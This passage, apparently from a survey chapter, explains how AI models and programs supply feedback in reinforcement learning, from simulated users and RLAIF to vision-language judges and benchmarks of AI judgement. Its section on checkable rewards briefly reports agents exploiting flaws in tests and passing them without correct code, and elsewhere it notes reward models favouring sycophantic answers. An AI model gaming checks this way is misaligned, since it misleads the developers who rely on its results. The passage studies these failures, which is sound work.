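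In these studies the gap was often modest, but it went in both directions, and nobody could have predicted which from the simulated results alone. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi noted in 2021 that researchers still needed to find out which features of human feedback cause the difference. Simulated trainers are an inexpensive way to discard algorithms that fail under mild faults, but they are much less reliable for choosing between two algorithms that both pass.

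### Language models in the role of the person

Researchers now also use language models to play the people in such tests. A language model can hold a conversation and react to surprises, which a set of rules can't do easily. But the result may depend heavily on the model. *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) kept the AI assistant fixed, as Gemini 3.7 Flash, and changed only the model that played its user in a cooking simulation. Each model played the same 90 episodes:

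| Model playing the user | Finished in time | Finished at all | User's words per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.9% | 56.7% | 229 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.3% | 48.9% | 215 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21.1% | 52.2% | 147 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.2% | 27.8% | 424 |

Chance could explain the differences among the first three success rates, but not the gap between them and the last. Someone who had tested the assistant only with Qwen would have seen it succeed in time in 2 of 90 episodes and might have blamed the assistant. These simulated users worked with an assistant rather than training it, but a language model playing a trainer could distort a test in the same way. Comparing a few models is a simple precaution, though their agreement wouldn't prove that any of them behaves like a person.

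### Letting an AI model give the feedback

An AI trainer usually gives preference comparisons, and the procedure is close to the one Christiano and colleagues used with people:

1. A person writes down the task, or the standard that answers should meet.
2. A program picks two clips or two answers and sends them to the AI model along with that description. The model chooses one, calls a tie or declines to answer.
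3. The program fits a reward model to these choices with the Bradley-Terry formula.
4. The agent trains on the reward model's predictions. If its behaviour changes a lot, the program goes back to step 2 with new pairs.

A language model's bias towards whichever answer comes first can distort step 2. To correct this, the program can run the comparison again with the order reversed and average the two results. If the model gives answer A an 80% chance of being better when A comes first and 50% when it comes second, the label becomes 65%.

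Developers first used AI feedback widely to train language models. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) had a model compare answers against written principles. These comparisons replaced human labels for harmlessness, but people still labelled helpfulness. Google's *RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback, 2023) compared AI and human feedback directly. On a summarisation task, people preferred summaries from a model trained on AI feedback to those from a baseline trained on neither 71% of the time. For a model trained on human feedback, the figure was 73%.

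AI feedback saves the most money on the long, difficult judgements that take people longest, which are also the ones where its accuracy is most in doubt. Suppose an AI model costs $2 per million tokens. A short comparison that takes 2,000 tokens then costs 0.4 cents, not much less than the 0.7 cents a person's comparison cost at the minimum wage in 2017. Checking a long technical answer with 30,000 tokens costs 6 cents, compared with $8.33 for ten minutes of an expert's time at $50 an hour. The pattern should hold at other token prices.

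### Robots with a vision-language model as judge

In robotics, the AI trainer has to judge pictures. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) used Google's Gemini as the judge for four simulated manipulation tasks and a real robot arm. It trained the policy directly on Gemini's labels, without a reward model. Vision-language models sometimes report things that are not in the picture, so the researchers expected some wrong labels and adjusted the training to tolerate them. People still judged whether the real arm had succeeded.

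Vision-language models also give no answer when two clips look alike. *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats this and the cost of each question as the two main obstacles. Its method asks only about pairs that are informative and easy to tell apart. The agent starts with a reward written by the vision-language model and moves to the learned preferences later. The method averaged 88.9% success across a set of manipulation tasks, 23.3 percentage points above the methods it was compared with. A real two-armed robot also learned three tasks this way.

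Replacing a human trainer with an AI judge can change which questions are worth asking. With a person, evenly matched pairs yield the most information. But if an AI judge declines to answer 80% of the time when the pair is even and never when there is a clear favourite, an even pair yields only 0.2 bits per question on average. A pair with a 95% favourite yields 0.29 bits, so it is the better choice.

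Other researchers use AI models without any human labels. *CoRe* (2026) splits the reward into a formal part and a learned correction, and *PrefCLM* (2024) pools the judgements of several language-model agents. Pooling helps if the agents make different mistakes, but if they make the same ones, perhaps because their training data overlapped, adding more agents only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

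A person can also label a few pairs of clips and let a program extend the labels to the rest. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts from ten labelled pairs. A model trained on large amounts of video turns each clip into a list of numbers, so that similar behaviour gets similar numbers. The program then calculates how strongly each unlabelled clip matches each labelled one.

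Suppose the trainer preferred clip A to clip B, and clips X and Y have no label. The program spreads a total weight of 1 over the possible matches, as cheaply as the distances between clips allow:

| | Matches A | Matches B |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Y | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The evidence that X relates to Y as A does to B is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the evidence for the reverse is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Dividing the difference, 0.15, by the largest possible difference, 0.25, gives a score of 0.6 in favour of X on a scale from −1 to 1. The program keeps labels whose scores are far enough from zero and fits the reward model to them.

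This method extended the ten labels to as many as 50,000 pairs, and the resulting agents beat those trained by other methods with equally few labels. But in the main simulated experiments, a scripted trainer supplied the ten labels using the true reward. If a person had mislabeled one of the ten, the mistake would have spread to thousands of pairs.

A program can limit this risk by asking a reliable trainer about the doubtful cases. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* also uses the trainer's answers to improve the AI judge. Reusing the improved judge on other tasks raised the total reduction in labels to as much as 90%.

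### How far AI judges agree with people

Agreement between language models and human judges varies too much for a single figure to be useful. Bavaresco (2025) compared the two on many language tasks. The models were reliable on some, but the results varied with the property being judged, the human judges' expertise and whether a person or a model had written the text. Anyone planning to use a model as a judge should therefore check it against people on the task at hand first.

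*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), one of the most careful tests of expert judgement, measures whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Experienced researchers scored proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Agreement was only 53% before discussion, and some of the disagreement came from people misreading a proposal. After discussion, agreement was 68% for judgements that the researchers felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues then kept only confident judgements with a score gap of at least two points, which left 92 pairs and an estimated human agreement of 77%.

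The best model in the August study, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels on 60% of pairs, and nearly all the others scored within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. General progress in AI doesn't seem to have helped much with this skill so far.

These were meant to be clear cases, so the models' mistakes were not limited to close calls. By the earlier formula, a judge who is right 77% of the time needs about 21 independent labels to settle a question with 95% confidence, while one who is right 60% of the time needs 150. Asking the same model 150 times would not produce 150 independent labels, because it would mostly repeat its mistakes.

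The gap is uncertain, however. Each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Fable 5 also reached 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If those pairs were all among the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it. Better instructions might fix that. A commenter on the forum LessWrong also objected that in *TASTE*, people spent only about ten minutes per proposal and the model used few tokens and had no web search, so neither gave a considered opinion. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the labels record what experts expected, which may differ from what would have worked.

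An AI judge may also lack the skills the work requires. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Judging such work is often easier than doing it, so the models might still be adequate judges, but developers should test this first. A judge that preferred its own style would be a bigger problem, because training could amplify that preference just as it can amplify people's taste for agreement. A judge from a different model family might help, but models trained on similar text could have similar preferences.

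### Which human faults disappear

An AI trainer doesn't get tired or bored and is available at night, so it can answer thousands of questions without the decline in feedback that human trainers often show. It can still fail to answer, as the vision-language models did when clips looked alike. A missing answer is easier to interpret when it comes from an AI trainer than from a person, because the AI trainer is known to have received the question.

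Latency matters less with an AI trainer because it usually judges recorded clips, so the program can match each answer to the behaviour it is about, however long the answer takes. But a model that needs two seconds to respond would still be too slow to correct a car as it drives if the car acts every 150 milliseconds.

An AI trainer with a fixed model and fixed instructions avoids the drift that occurs when a human trainer gradually becomes stricter. But if the user's wishes change, the AI trainer will keep rewarding the old behaviour until someone rewrites the instructions.

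AI trainers still make errors on hard judgements. These errors may be more harmful than those of a group of people, because a single model that labels every pair applies the same misconception throughout. Human bias can also return through the written standard the model applies, or through the human judgements used to train it. In the sycophancy experiments, some reward models trained partly on AI judgements still gave higher scores to responses that agreed with the user.

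### Rewards that a program can check

Some tasks need no trainer's opinion because a program can check the result. It can compare the answer to a sum with the known solution, run code on a set of tests, or verify a formal proof line by line. The agent receives a reward of 1 if the check succeeds and 0 otherwise, and can practise as often as computing power allows. HIL-SERL similarly used a classifier to detect whether its robots had finished a task, although the classifier had learned from examples and could be wrong.

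A check's reliability depends on its coverage, and small gaps matter most on hard tasks. Suppose an agent solves 10% of its programming problems, and the tests also pass 5% of its wrong programs. Out of 100 attempts, 10 correct programs and 4.5 wrong ones earn a reward, so 31% of the rewards go to wrong programs. Unlike a person's random mistakes, these errors are repeatable, so an agent that finds a flaw in the tests can earn the reward every time. Wen and colleagues' programs, for example, passed simple tests without being correct.

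AI systems have done very well where the measure is good. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten faults in language models, such as deception and sycophancy, and scored each attempt on public benchmarks. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results.

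*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) found a similar result for designing experiments. Models planned a series of experiments on a fixed research problem, another AI agent carried them out, and the final score measured how well the plan had worked. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same score as the best human expert with less than half the computing effort (a 2.3-fold advantage, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and at about a thirtieth of the cost.

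This seems to contradict *TASTE*, but the tasks differ. In *TasteVal* the model sees the result of each experiment and can change its plan, whereas in *TASTE* it has to say which proposal is better before anyone has tried either. A model can be good at improving a measured result but poor at judging an idea without one.

Much of the work people want done is of the second kind. In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) calls tasks with a numeric, easily verified result "number-go-up tasks" and argues for handing more of them to AI. Testing how well a model resists attempts to bypass its safeguards is often such a task, but predicting whether a safety method will still work on more capable models is not, because those models don't exist yet. Even when there is a number, a person has to decide whether raising it is worthwhile, as the boat race showed.
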